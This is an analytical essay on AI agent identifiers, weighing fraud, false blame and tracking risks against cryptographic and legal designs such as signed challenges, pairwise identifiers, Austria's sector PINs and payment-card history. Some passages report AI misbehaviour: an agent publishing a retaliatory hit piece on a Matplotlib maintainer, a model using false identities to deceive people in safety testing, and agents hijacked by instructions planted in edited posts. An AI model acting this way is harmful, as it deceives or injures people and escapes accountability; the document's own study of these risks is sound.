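If Ana had an identifier that stayed the same across all her agents, hotels, advertisers and the police might want it as much as the airline. The history of Social Security numbers and Korean resident numbers suggests that they would find uses for it, and that some of those uses would hurt people. The argument has four premises:

1. People find new uses for identifiers that are widespread, stable and cheap to check.
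2. Agent IDs will be widespread, stable and cheap to check.
3. Relying parties will read more into an agent ID than it proves.
4. The organisations that choose weak checks won't bear most of the losses.

If all four are true, fraud, false blame or tracking should follow.

Tracking could begin as soon as agent IDs are common and stable, even if everyone interprets them correctly. Fraud and false blame require someone to draw a wrong conclusion from an ID, and fraud will probably last only if the losses fall on someone other than the person who made that mistake.

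### Whether agent IDs will be common and stable

People tend to reuse convenient identifiers, though we can't tell from the famous cases how often this ends badly. Whether agent IDs will be convenient enough to reuse is less clear, since many agents still work without one. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes data that the security company Cequence collected at a large phone company. In September 2026, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on the phone company's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The software logged in, passed the second login check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

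When a new browser version came out, the phone company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but almost all of this traffic switched within about 48 hours, as if one company were updating all its machines. This pattern made the traffic look automated, but it seemed harmless and continued under monitoring, without either the agent or the phone company needing an agent ID.

Some developers have started giving agents permanent IDs. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, an agent's owner gets a unique token that leads to a file describing the agent. Nobody can delete the record. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found many registered IDs but limited evidence of working services or reputations behind them, and a small number of owners accounted for much of the activity. Other groups are building their own systems,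 including the FIDO Alliance and GLEIF, the foundation behind the legal entity identifier (McConvey, 2026, *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*). If several systems survive, no single ID will be as widespread as the Social Security number.

Agent IDs could still become common without a law. Chan and colleagues compare them to HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. No central authority enforced HTTPS, but websites adopted it after browser makers and search engines pushed for it. Services could encourage agent IDs similarly, for example by letting an agent with an ID skip the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

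A computer can check a signed ID in a fraction of a second. Whether the ID is stable depends on its design. An ID for one conversation may be useless a day later, but a blockchain record could follow an agent for years. So the second premise isn't true yet, and the designers of these systems can still influence whether it becomes true.

### What people read into a name

During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. The visits came from attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. According to Pogorelec, they all went to the login page and produced errors. There were about 50% more of them than genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

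The same month, Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, reported on a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. It searched websites for exposed passwords, private keys and configuration files.

Like the scrapers that posed as Googlebot, these attackers presumably hoped for lenient treatment. Their use of the name is evidence of what they expected, but the failed logins don't show that the marketplace trusted it. The phone company's case is evidence against such trust, since the harmless traffic kept its access because of its behaviour.

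Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a clearer case of people reading too much into an ID. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and its apparently spontaneous discussions impressed some well-known AI researchers. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI program, and people could post as agents. Many readers took a registration to mean that an AI was speaking, when it showed only that somebody had created an account.

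### Who pays for a weak check

Microsoft's Entra, which many companies use to manage logins, now issues identities to AI agents. A software maker creates a template called a blueprint, from which its customers' agents get their identities. The blueprint holds the credentials used to log in, while each agent's identity holds its permissions (Compass Security, 2026). Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that someone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as every agent made from it, including agents at other companies.

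If a software maker protects its blueprint badly, its customers may suffer most of the damage. They could sue or switch suppliers, but they would first have to find out what went wrong. This fits the fourth premise fairly well.

The premise is weaker for purchases, because an airline that sells a ticket to an impostor's agent may have to refund the real customer and so has a reason to check carefully. But if a website wrongly bans Ana because somebody copied her agent's ID, the website loses one customer, while Ana may lose access to something she needs and have to prove that she did nothing wrong.

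### What a signature changes

Someone could object that signed agent IDs have little in common with Social Security numbers. A thief who knows a person's number can recite it, but a thief who knows an agent's signed ID can't produce its signatures. The owner of a stolen private key can also revoke it and get another, while most Americans keep one number for life.

The earlier calculation about leaks supports this objection. A number held by 50 organisations, each with a 0.5% yearly risk of a leak, had about an 8% chance of staying secret for ten years. An agent's private key may have only one holder, however many services check its signatures. At the same yearly risk, that would raise the chance to about 95%. If the holder also replaced the key every year, the chance that a thief had the current one would never exceed 0.5%.

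Moltbook's worst failure also supports the objection. Wiz found that an unprotected database let anyone read 1.5 million API tokens, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Anyone who had copied a token could have posted as that agent. Moltbook closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. If Moltbook had used signatures instead of tokens, it would have needed to store only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate an agent.

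So agent IDs are unlikely to repeat the Social Security number's history if services require signatures, though the IDs could still be misused in other ways.

Attackers can steal the secrets that programs use to prove their identity. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI tool to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. An attacker with one of these secrets could act inside the organisation that ran the application by sending requests that its systems would accept as authentic. These were ordinary application secrets, not agent IDs, but many agents will also depend on OAuth. A developer can leave a private key in published code as easily as an OAuth secret.

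Sharing one key among many agents makes theft rarer but worse. Suppose 10,000 agents have separate keys, each with a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year. Thieves would get about 50 keys. If all the agents shared one key with the same chance of leaking, there would be a 0.5% chance that thieves could impersonate all 10,000. The average number of agents exposed is the same, but revoking the shared key would also stop every honest agent that used it, so the company responsible might hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

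Revocation doesn't help with a hijacked agent until somebody notices the hijacking, because the agent keeps signing with its own key. Wiz also found that anyone could edit posts on Moltbook, and changed one to prove it. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have planted instructions for them there. An agent that followed those instructions elsewhere would still have presented a valid ID. Wiz did not report that anyone had hijacked agents this way.

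A signature also can't make up for a careless registration. In November 2026, Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) warned that Microsoft's agent identities inherit many of the weaknesses of its older system for applications. According to eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026), Proofpoint's researchers showed that an attacker could create agent identities in a victim's organisation if the victim approved one third-party agent. This was a demonstration rather than a reported crime. Agents may also invent identities without a criminal's help. According to Egypt Independent's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026), an Anthropic model used false identities to deceive real people during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

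Owners can lend or sell genuine IDs. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could damage its reputation, but someone who sells an ID and never needs it again has no such worry. Ethereum's standard makes agent IDs transferable and lets clients give each agent a score from 0 to 100. A buyer could therefore take over an ID with good scores and use it for a different agent. There seems to be no public record of such a sale, and the scores may not be worth buying at present, because more than half of the reviewers on each of three blockchains that use the standard behaved like coordinated fake accounts.

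Finally, people may take a valid ID to mean that an agent is safe, just as many take the browser padlock to mean that a website is safe. In October 2025, Techzine described an attack called CoPhish, in which the attacker builds a malicious agent with Microsoft's own tools. The link to the agent leads to a real Microsoft site, so a user who carefully checks the address will find nothing wrong. The agent then asks for permission to act on the user's account. Ethereum's standard states that it can prove that a description belongs to an agent, but not that the agent works or is "non-malicious".

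### Tracking people through their agents

Better signatures don't prevent tracking, and might make it more accurate. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies used to track people across websites. An agent that works for someone for years could reveal a lot about that person's preferences. Advertisers might then try to influence what the agent buys, and political campaigns might try to reach the user through the agent.

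They also expect pressure to attach more data to IDs. If agents that abused a service often showed certain patterns of activity, companies would want to record those patterns. Companies might then rank users and turn away people whose behaviour merely resembled that of fraudsters. Software for detecting abusive language has similarly rated African American English as more offensive than it is.

Flanagan has the same worry about linking a person's activities. Someone might use an agent because of a disability, to look for work without telling a current client, or to find out whether they can afford to retire. A website's operator can know that it is dealing with an agent without knowing whose agent it is, but Flanagan warns that the information the operator demands before trusting the agent may reveal who the person is.

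Flanagan points out that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. In the sample that Pogorelec describes, 85% of 281,627 agent visits involved only reading pages or comparing products. Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behaviour and saving extra checks for actions such as payments and account changes. Cequence sells this kind of monitoring, and watching everything a visitor does raises privacy problems too. Still, a website can often protect itself this way without a permanent ID.

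Websites may want IDs for other reasons. Flanagan notes that agents threaten some companies' business by finding and buying the right product without seeing an advertisement. These companies might use IDs to slow agents down or charge them more, and call this a security measure.

Certifying that an agent is safe could require even more personal data. Chan and colleagues imagine a third party that reads an agent's history, checks that nobody has planted instructions in it, and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. They acknowledge that this certifier would see the whole history. A personal agent's history could reveal the user's illnesses, travel plans and romantic partners. A government that controlled the certifier could learn all this about everyone who needed an ID, and people in authoritarian countries would have little protection.

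One way to avoid this would be to require IDs only for agents run by businesses and governments. Private users would still be responsible for the instructions they gave, and a court could order their identity disclosed after a crime. That would protect Ana's privacy, but it would leave private users' agents without IDs, and those agents can do harm too.

### Victims of agents that nobody can trace

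In 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The agent searched through his earlier contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. Nobody admitted to running the agent. Shambaugh warned that society can't handle agents that "decouple actions from consequences", according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

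The operator came forward six days after the article appeared, but remained anonymous. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, says the operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator had also switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Each company could have given an investigator only part of the agent's activity, even if all of them had cooperated.

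An ID traceable to the operator would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to or sue, but it probably wouldn't have shown how much the operator was to blame. Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had been pretending to be an agent. An investigator would need the operator's messages to the agent to decide between these.

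An operator who wanted to stay anonymous wouldn't have volunteered for an ID, so GitHub would have had to require one from everyone. The benefit to victims therefore depends partly on the compulsory use that worries critics.

Leaving agents untraceable doesn't prevent false blame either. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Another victim might have published similar clues, and strangers might have picked the wrong person.

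Chan and colleagues describe another case for IDs, in which an agent malfunctions and spams one website after another. Each website can block the agent's access token, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If it used one ID everywhere, its victims could all report the same agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. But the websites could also use that ID to compare records about the agent's user, which would make people easier to track unless somebody controlled who could link the records.

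### How likely each new use is

Services will very probably require IDs, at least for payments and other risky actions. This is part of what the designers intend, and it may be reasonable for a large bank transfer. It would be more worrying if websites required an ID just to read a page. Chan and colleagues fear that agents without IDs could become so disadvantaged that people would have little choice but to accept the tracking.

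Joining records is also likely wherever an agent shows the same ID to many services, because it takes little effort and the people affected may never find out. It is much less likely if each service sees a different ID, although a name, a payment card or an unusual request could still connect the records.

Investigators will almost certainly use agent IDs as evidence, and they should, because an ID can lead them to useful logs. False blame will probably be less common than tracking, but it could be much worse for the people accused. The risk of false blame depends on whether companies and courts check the logs or stop at the ID.

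Fraud on the scale seen with Social Security numbers is the least likely outcome if services check signatures, because merely knowing an ID would then be of little use to a thief. These checks matter because attackers already use unsigned names, as the marketplace found. With checks in place, fraud is more likely to come from stolen keys and careless registration. Incidents might be rare but large, because one key can control many agents.

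### Signs of drift

Outsiders could detect some of these changes before they caused much harm:

- Services begin to accept unsigned IDs. Researchers could test this by sending harmless requests under a well-known agent's name, without a signature, and seeing whether websites treated them better than anonymous requests.
- Unrelated services require the same ID. It would be a bad sign if an airline, a pharmacy and a job site all demanded the same registry number, especially if proof of permission would have been enough.
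- ID records grow. A registry might start with an agent's provider and permissions, then add its user's complaint history or a risk score.
- Companies treat IDs as conclusive in disputes. A bank might refuse a refund because the customer's agent ID was on the payment, without checking whether someone had stolen the key or hijacked the agent. Consumer groups could count these refusals.
- People trade reputable IDs. The clearest evidence would be old IDs with good scores selling for much more than it costs to register a new one. On a public blockchain, researchers could also look for IDs that change owners soon after earning good scores and then attract complaints.

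## Technical designs that limit reuse

Designers can make agent IDs harder to misuse, but each technique prevents only some kinds of misuse. For example, signatures stop a thief from using a copied ID as a password, but they don't stop two companies from comparing their records.

### Signing a fresh challenge

Suppose Ana has an account with a luggage shop that keeps her card details and accepts orders from her agent, whose ID is `tripwell-4.2:8f3c91`. When an order arrives, the shop looks up the agent's ID in its customer list and charges the matching customer's card. A dishonest ticket site that the agent visited last week has the ID in its log. The site uses the ID to order a $480 suitcase from the shop for delivery to another address. The shop charges Ana's card and ships the suitcase.

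To prevent this, the shop could store the agent's public key when Ana opens her account. Before accepting an order, it would send the buyer a new random number, called a challenge, and ask for a signature on a message like this:

```
Shop:        luggage.example
Challenge:   94c07be1...
Order:       one suitcase, $480
Deliver to:  Ana's home
```

The shop would check the signature with the stored public key. It would also confirm that the message contains the number it has just sent and the order it received. The ticket site could try several tricks, all of which would have passed the old check:

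| What the ticket site sends with the copied ID | Why the order fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | There is no signature |
| A signature made with the site's own key | It doesn't match the stored public key |
| A signature from one of Ana's earlier orders | It covers an old challenge |
| A new signature that the site got from Ana's agent | The signed message names the ticket site, not the shop |

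In the last trick, the ticket site would start an order at the shop, receive the shop's challenge and pass it to Ana's agent as its own. If the agent signed only the number, the ticket site would get the signature the shop had asked for. The shop can prevent this by requiring its name in the signed message, provided that the agent's software fills in the name of the site it is actually connected to.

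A thief who steals the private key can still buy the suitcase, and so can anyone who tricks the agent into ordering it.

### Permission for one job

A signature shows which key someone used, but not what the key's holder may do. In OAuth, the permission comes in a token, and most tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to tie a token to a private key. For Ana's flight it would work like this:

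1. Her agent generates a pair of keys and asks the airline's login server for a token. It signs the request to prove that it holds the private key.
2. The server issues a token that works only with that key. The token can also name the service that may accept it, the permitted action and an expiry time.
3. With each request, the agent sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token. The airline can require a random value of its own as well, which makes this a fresh challenge.
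4. The airline checks the proof and confirms that its key matches the token's.

An agent has to present its token to each service that requires it, so a fake or hacked service could try the token elsewhere. Naming the recipient in the token would prevent this, but Fett and colleagues write that many organisations have found it too cumbersome. Tying the token to a key helps even when the token names no recipient, because the fake or hacked service can't sign a proof for another address without the key.

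The proof covers the address of the booking page but not the contents of the booking, so the spending limit in the token has to stop the agent from buying a $900 ticket. If Ana later disputes the purchase, the proof will show that someone with the agent's key sent a booking request at a certain time, but not which flight or price they asked for.

Malicious code inside the agent's software can use the key directly. It can also sign proofs with future times and send them to an attacker, but a random value from the airline prevents this. Fett and colleagues think there is probably no feasible defence against direct use of the key except keeping such code out. An agent that follows planted instructions poses the same problem.

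A permission that lasts ten minutes and works with only one airline is hard to reuse, as is a payment card token that works at only one shop. But every proof also contains the agent's public key. If the agent uses the same key at the airline and the hotel, the two companies can use it to match their records. The agent should therefore use a separate key for each service.

### A different identifier for each service

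A service may also want to recognise Ana when she returns, perhaps with a different agent. The pairwise identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would allow this. They don't prescribe a formula, but a registry could calculate the identifiers with a keyed hash:

identifier = HMAC(*k*, *r* ‖ *s*)

Here *r* is the registry's secret record number for Ana, *s* is the service's name, and ‖ means joining the two. HMAC is a standard function that scrambles this text with a secret key, *k*, which only the registry holds. Changing any of the inputs produces an unrelated result. With invented results, two services might receive:

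| Service | Text that goes into the calculation | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | *r* ‖ airline.example | `7c1e09b4...` |
| Hotel | *r* ‖ hotel.example | `e25a4f83...` |

The registry gets the same result for the airline every time, so the airline can ban all agents acting for Ana, including new ones, without the hotel learning about it.

The secret key is essential if someone could guess *r*. Suppose *r* were a nine-digit number and the registry used a hash without a key. The hotel could calculate both companies' identifiers for all billion possible numbers in a few seconds at most on a good graphics card, then match every customer. With a random 128-bit key, trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

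The registry can still link the two values because it has the key. If several shops registered under one shared name, they would all receive the same identifier, so somebody has to control what counts as a service.

Separate identifiers also make some investigations slower, because only the registry can tell ten websites that the same principal's agent is spamming them all.

### Austria's sector identifiers

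Austria introduced a system of this kind in 2004. Each area of government, such as tax or health, gets its own identifier for a resident. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, give the formula as

identifier = Hash(Encrypt(*key*, *resident number*), *service or sector*)

In Austria, a central authority encrypts a person's number in the residents' register to produce a "sourcePIN". It then combines the sourcePIN with a code for the sector and hashes the result to produce a sector identifier. Digital Austria's *Sector-specific personal identifier (ssPIN)*, a government guide, states that nobody can recover the sourcePIN from the sector identifier.

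The final hash has no key of its own, so anyone with a person's sourcePIN could calculate all their sector identifiers. The law therefore restricts the sourcePIN. *The Austrian E-Government Act* (2004, since amended) allowed it to be stored permanently only on the person's own "citizen card".

The Act also restricted the sector identifiers. If the tax office needed to send a file to the health authorities, it could get the person's health identifier only in encrypted form, and only the health authorities could decrypt it. The encryption had to include changing data, so even the encrypted version revealed nothing about the person. Agencies could not print the identifiers in letters, which avoided the problem of American Medicare cards that displayed Social Security numbers. In identifiers for company use, the company's own number replaced the sector code, and a company that used another company's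 identifiers without permission risked a fine of up to €20,000.

The central authority can link a person's identifiers across sectors and identify them, for example after a false statement. The hash can't be reversed, so the authority either computes the identifier for each resident until one matches or consults a table of issued identifiers. Austria has about nine million residents, so a thief with the secret key and a copy of the register could do the same in minutes.

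The authority also takes part in every login that uses these identifiers. According to Krenn and colleagues, it learns who uses which service, when and how often, and it receives more than 2.5 billion queries a year. Even an intruder with read-only access to this data could build detailed profiles of millions of people.

Separate identifiers also do not hide people from the services they use. The login page for the Austrian government portal oesterreich.gv.at lists the data it passes on, which include the user's name, date of birth, one readable identifier and encrypted identifiers for other areas. Two agencies with names and birth dates could match most of their records without an ID number, as the American register of suspended driving licences did in the 1970s. Austria's design removes the easiest way to join records but leaves the other ways to be regulated by law.

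Krenn and colleagues propose letting people calculate their own identifiers, so the authority would no longer see every login. Austria's citizen card once allowed this, but a service couldn't tell a genuine identifier from a random string. In the new design, the user's device adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the identifier is genuine without revealing whose it is. On 2022 hardware, producing the identifier and proof took about 5 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 8. The authority would still create everyone's keys and could link identifiers or identify the people behind them. The researchers have built only a prototype.

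### Showing less and cancelling credentials

Suppose the registry gives Ana's agent a credential containing her name, her $600 limit and the agent's provider. The airline needs only the limit. Selective disclosure lets the agent show that field and hide the others. In one common method, the registry adds a random string to each field, computes a digest of each result and signs the list of digests. The agent sends the airline the signed list, the limit and its random string. The airline recomputes the limit's digest and finds it in the list. Without the random strings, the airline could discover Ana's name by computing digests of common names until one matched.

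The airline and the hotel could still match their records by comparing the signed lists. To prevent this, the registry would have to give the agent several copies of the credential, each with different random strings, so the agent could use a new one for each service. The airline could also refuse to sell a ticket until the agent revealed Ana's name. Chan and colleagues point out that once someone has a user's identity, it is hard to stop them from passing it on.

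The registry also needs a way to cancel credentials before they expire, in case someone steals the key. It could publish a list with one bit per credential, showing whether it is still valid. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes, so each service could download all of it every hour without revealing which customer it was checking. If services asked the registry about each credential instead, the registry would see everywhere Ana's agent went. With hourly downloads, a cancelled credential might still work for up to an hour. Services could also match customers by comparing their credentials' positions in the list, so copies of a credential for different services need different positions.

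Short-lived credentials don't need a revocation list, but an agent can still buy a flight with one that expires in ten minutes. A revocation list also helps only if services check it, and the default tools for verifying Nikon's signed photographs did not check for revoked certificates.

### Evidence that expires

If Ana complains about her ticket four months later, the airline will want the signed request, and an investigator will want to know which agent sent it and whom it acted for. An investigator looking into a fraud ring will also want to match identifiers across companies. These uses require lasting records that someone can link. Protecting Ana's privacy requires records that are short-lived and hard to link, because a thief, an advertiser or a government could otherwise use them to reconstruct what she did.

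The simplest compromise is to delete records after a set time. Chan and colleagues suggest that the right period may depend on the field, as banks, for example, must keep records for fixed periods. But Ana has to trust the airline to delete them. For stronger protection, the registry could encrypt the link between her and each identifier with a key for that month, then destroy the key after two years. After that, even a court couldn't recover the link from the registry's files, unless someone had copied the key or the link first.

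Another option is to make evidence deniable from the start. Ana's agent and the airline could share a secret key and use it to authenticate their messages. The airline would know that a message came from the agent, because only the two of them had the key and the airline hadn't written the message itself. But it couldn't prove this to anyone else, because it could have written the message. Publishing old email keys has a similar effect after a delay. Deniability could also hurt Ana, because if the airline confirmed her $600 limit this way and later denied it, she would have trouble proving the confirmation.

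No retention period satisfies both sides, but services could keep records longer when more is at stake. A purchase might leave a signed receipt that lasts until the deadline for disputes, and a price comparison might leave almost nothing. Most agent visits in Cequence's sample involved only reading pages or comparing products, so this would remove many records, including some useful ones, because an agent looking for a website's weaknesses may at first seem to be just reading.

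### Replacing keys and algorithms

All these designs depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

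HAWK hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover the key by solving far easier problems in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, or from about 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. Larger versions were still impractical to attack.

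NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its designers. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the scheme can still be secure, but not efficiently enough to compete. He adds that a human reached similar results later the same week. The competition worked as intended, because the weakness was found before anyone had deployed HAWK.

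Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the weaknesses are.

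If attackers could work out private keys from public ones, they could impersonate every agent that used the affected algorithm. Giving each agent another key of the same kind wouldn't help, so services would have to switch algorithms. This is much easier if the designers planned for it. Fett and colleagues' proofs, for example, include the name of the algorithm the agent used, and each service decides which algorithms to accept. A service must eventually reject the old algorithm, or attackers will keep using it.

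An agent's ID should also be separate from its key, so that the agent can change keys without losing its history. Normally the agent can sign its new public key with its old private key. Once the old algorithm is broken, an attacker could forge that signature, and the registry would need another way to confirm who owns the ID, so it is safer to change keys before then.

The designs that protect privacy best may be among the slowest to replace. Pairwise identifiers are harder to update because they depend on the secret key. If Austria's authority changed its key, every resident's identifiers would change, and agencies would need a table of old and new values to match their existing files to the new identifiers. The current system uses two old algorithms, 3DES and SHA-1, and has no provision for changing keys. Krenn and colleagues say that building an efficient, quantum-resistant version of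 their own design remains an open problem.

Once anyone can forge signatures made with an algorithm, even a receipt signed years earlier proves little unless an independent timestamp shows that it existed before the algorithm failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought that AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, because engineers were already replacing older algorithms. That is encouraging for agent IDs, which are new enough to be updated.

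### Agents that people run themselves

Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no company like Tripwell to issue its ID or keep its logs. Signed challenges still work, because anyone can generate a pair of keys, and tokens tied to a key work too. Fett and colleagues designed their version of these tokens partly for apps that run on a user's own device and don't authenticate themselves to the login server. Ana could log in to the airline and give her own agent permission to spend $600 without the airline needing to know who made the software.

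Pairwise identifiers are more difficult. Ana's computer could calculate them from her own secret, but if the airline banned her, she could choose a new secret and return as a stranger. To make a ban last, somebody has to check that each person gets only one secret. The Austrian researchers' design would let a home computer produce identifiers that services could trust, but only after an authority had issued the person's key.

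Claims about the software are the hardest to support. Ana can sign a statement that her agent runs an unmodified version of some program, but the airline has only her word for it. Special hardware can check which software a computer is running, but the airline then has to trust the hardware's maker, and people who modify their agents may fail the check. After an incident, the person under investigation also holds the logs and may delete or alter them.

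Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. A self-run agent may have no domain, so a similar certificate might confirm only that the agent controls its own key, which a signed challenge already shows. To make the agent's owner traceable, the service would have to check the owner's identity and would then hold the same sensitive records as a registry.

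Websites could still accept self-run agents for many purchases. An airline that accepts any key Ana has authorized can sell a ticket to the agent she runs herself. If the airline accepts only agents signed by large AI companies, it will turn her agent away, even though a company's signature wouldn't show that she had agreed to the purchase.

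## Laws and institutions that limit reuse

Technical designs can't stop an airline from keeping Ana's records for years or demanding her name. Laws can limit what organisations do with an identifier, decide who pays for misuse and help people contest a false match, though many such laws have had large exceptions.

### Limits on purpose

Section 7 of the US Privacy Act of 1974, which followed the 1973 committee's warning, made it illegal for a government agency to deny someone a legal right or benefit for refusing to give their Social Security number. An agency that asked for the number had to explain whether giving it was compulsory and how the agency would use it. But the section didn't cover private businesses, and it exempted disclosures required by federal law and record systems for which the number was already required under rules from before 1975.

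In 1976 Congress again widened use of the Social Security number by letting states require it for taxes, welfare and driving licences. In 1996 it told states to record the number on applications for professional and marriage licences, to help find parents who owed child support. Rosenzweig told members of Congress in 2018 that Congress bore "much of the blame" for the number's uses. Section 7 of the Privacy Act still restricted demands for the number where no exception applied. In the mid-2000s, for example, federal courts ruled that Georgia had illegally required people to give their full number when registering to vote.

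In 2015 Congress ordered Social Security numbers removed from Medicare cards, and from 2018 the Medicare agency sent about 60 million people new cards with random 11-character identifiers. Thieves can still use a Medicare identifier to bill the programme for equipment nobody ordered, but it won't help them open a bank account. The agency can also change the identifier after a leak, without affecting the person's tax or pension records.

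After banning websites from collecting resident numbers, South Korea went further and, since August 2014, has required organisations of any kind to have a specific legal basis for handling them. When the shopping site Coupang announced in November 2025 that thieves had taken data from 33.7 million accounts, the stolen details it listed included names, addresses and phone numbers, but no resident numbers. That is an improvement on the Nate breach, though one case can't show how well the law works in general.

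After Korea removed the resident number from most websites, site operators still wanted to recognise people. They now usually verify users through phone carriers and other approved companies, which calculate a code called "connecting information" from the resident number. Every website gets the same code for the same person, so the code is just as good as the number for joining records. Legislators regulated the code in 2024 instead of abolishing it.

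In 1991, Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled that a uniform personal number for unrestricted use was unconstitutional, and that the state couldn't collect personal data without a definite purpose. The court objected in particular to joining records. A 1996 law set up separate codes for tax, social insurance and the population register. Hungarian offices still commonly ask for a person's birth date, birthplace and mother's maiden name, which together can match most records without a number.

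In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar identity system but struck down the provision that let private companies use the number under a contract. It also cut the limit on keeping authentication records from five years to six months. Within a year, Parliament partly reversed the ruling on companies by letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar to verify customers who agreed. In 2025 the government issued rules that let other businesses apply for permission to do so.

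In each of these countries, organisations that could no longer use a number still needed to recognise people. Medicare and Hungary gave them numbers with narrower uses, and those changes have lasted fairly well. India's ruling left banks and phone companies without an equally convenient substitute, so it isn't surprising that they got Aadhaar back.

### Publishing the number

Rosenzweig thought a ban on using the Social Security number as proof of identity would be slow and expensive to enforce. He suggested, partly as a thought experiment, that the government publish everyone's name and number in a sort of phone book. Businesses could no longer pretend that the number was secret, and he predicted that they would stop using it as proof within three to five years. Until then, thieves would have the book too, and their victims would bear much of the cost.

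Estonia has shown that a public ID number can work if nobody accepts it as proof of identity. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, an Estonian digital policy specialist, writes that the country's 11-digit personal code appears on invoices and class lists, and that knowing someone's code gets you "precisely nothing". To log in or sign something, people need a separate device and a PIN. Ilves says Estonia has no meaningful problem with people exploiting stolen numbers, though he gives no fraud figures.

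A public number does not prevent tracking. Estonia's state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools file a person's records under the same code, so the country relies on law and access controls to keep those records separate.

### How payment cards changed

Payment card numbers had the same problem as the Social Security number, and the card industry has partly fixed it. In the 1950s and 1960s, a shop pressed the card against a paper slip to copy its raised number, and the customer signed the slip. The bank used the number to identify which account to charge. Once shops began taking orders by phone, anyone who found a discarded slip could use the number to buy things.

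Banks began putting magnetic stripes on cards in the 1970s. They later added a code to the stripe, calculated with a secret key, so a thief who had only a receipt couldn't make a working copy of the card. But a thief who copied the whole stripe got the code too. In the late 1990s card companies began printing a different security code on cards for phone and internet orders, and they forbade shops to store it after a payment. The ban protected customers when someone stole a shop's database, but customers still gave the same code to every online shop, including fake ones.

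A chip card contains a secret key that never leaves the chip. For each payment, the chip uses the key to calculate a new code from the amount, a random number supplied by the shop's terminal and other details. The bank checks the code, and a thief who copies it can't reuse it. Phones and many online shops now use tokens, which are substitute card numbers that work only on one device or at one shop. If thieves steal a shop's tokens, the bank can cancel them without replacing anyone's card.

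In shops that use chips, the card number is again just an identifier, but online, the number and the printed code are still sometimes enough to buy something.

### Whether liability drove the change

American law limited a credit card customer's loss from fraud to $50, so banks and shops had to divide the rest. When someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real one usually paid. So a shop that spent several hundred dollars on a chip reader would mostly have saved the bank money.

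In 2011 Visa announced that, from October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit copy of a chip card would shift to the shop where it was used if the shop had no chip reader. The other big card companies made similar rules. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had switched to chips fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019.

Some of that fraud probably moved elsewhere. Britain had shifted liability in 2005, and the banks' trade body, APACS, published annual losses:

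| Type of fraud on British cards | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £114.5 million | £54.1 million |
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7 million | £169.8 million |
| Phone, post and internet orders | £150.8 million | £328.4 million |

Thieves could still copy the stripe from a British card and use the copy in countries without chip readers. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so remote fraud would have risen anyway.

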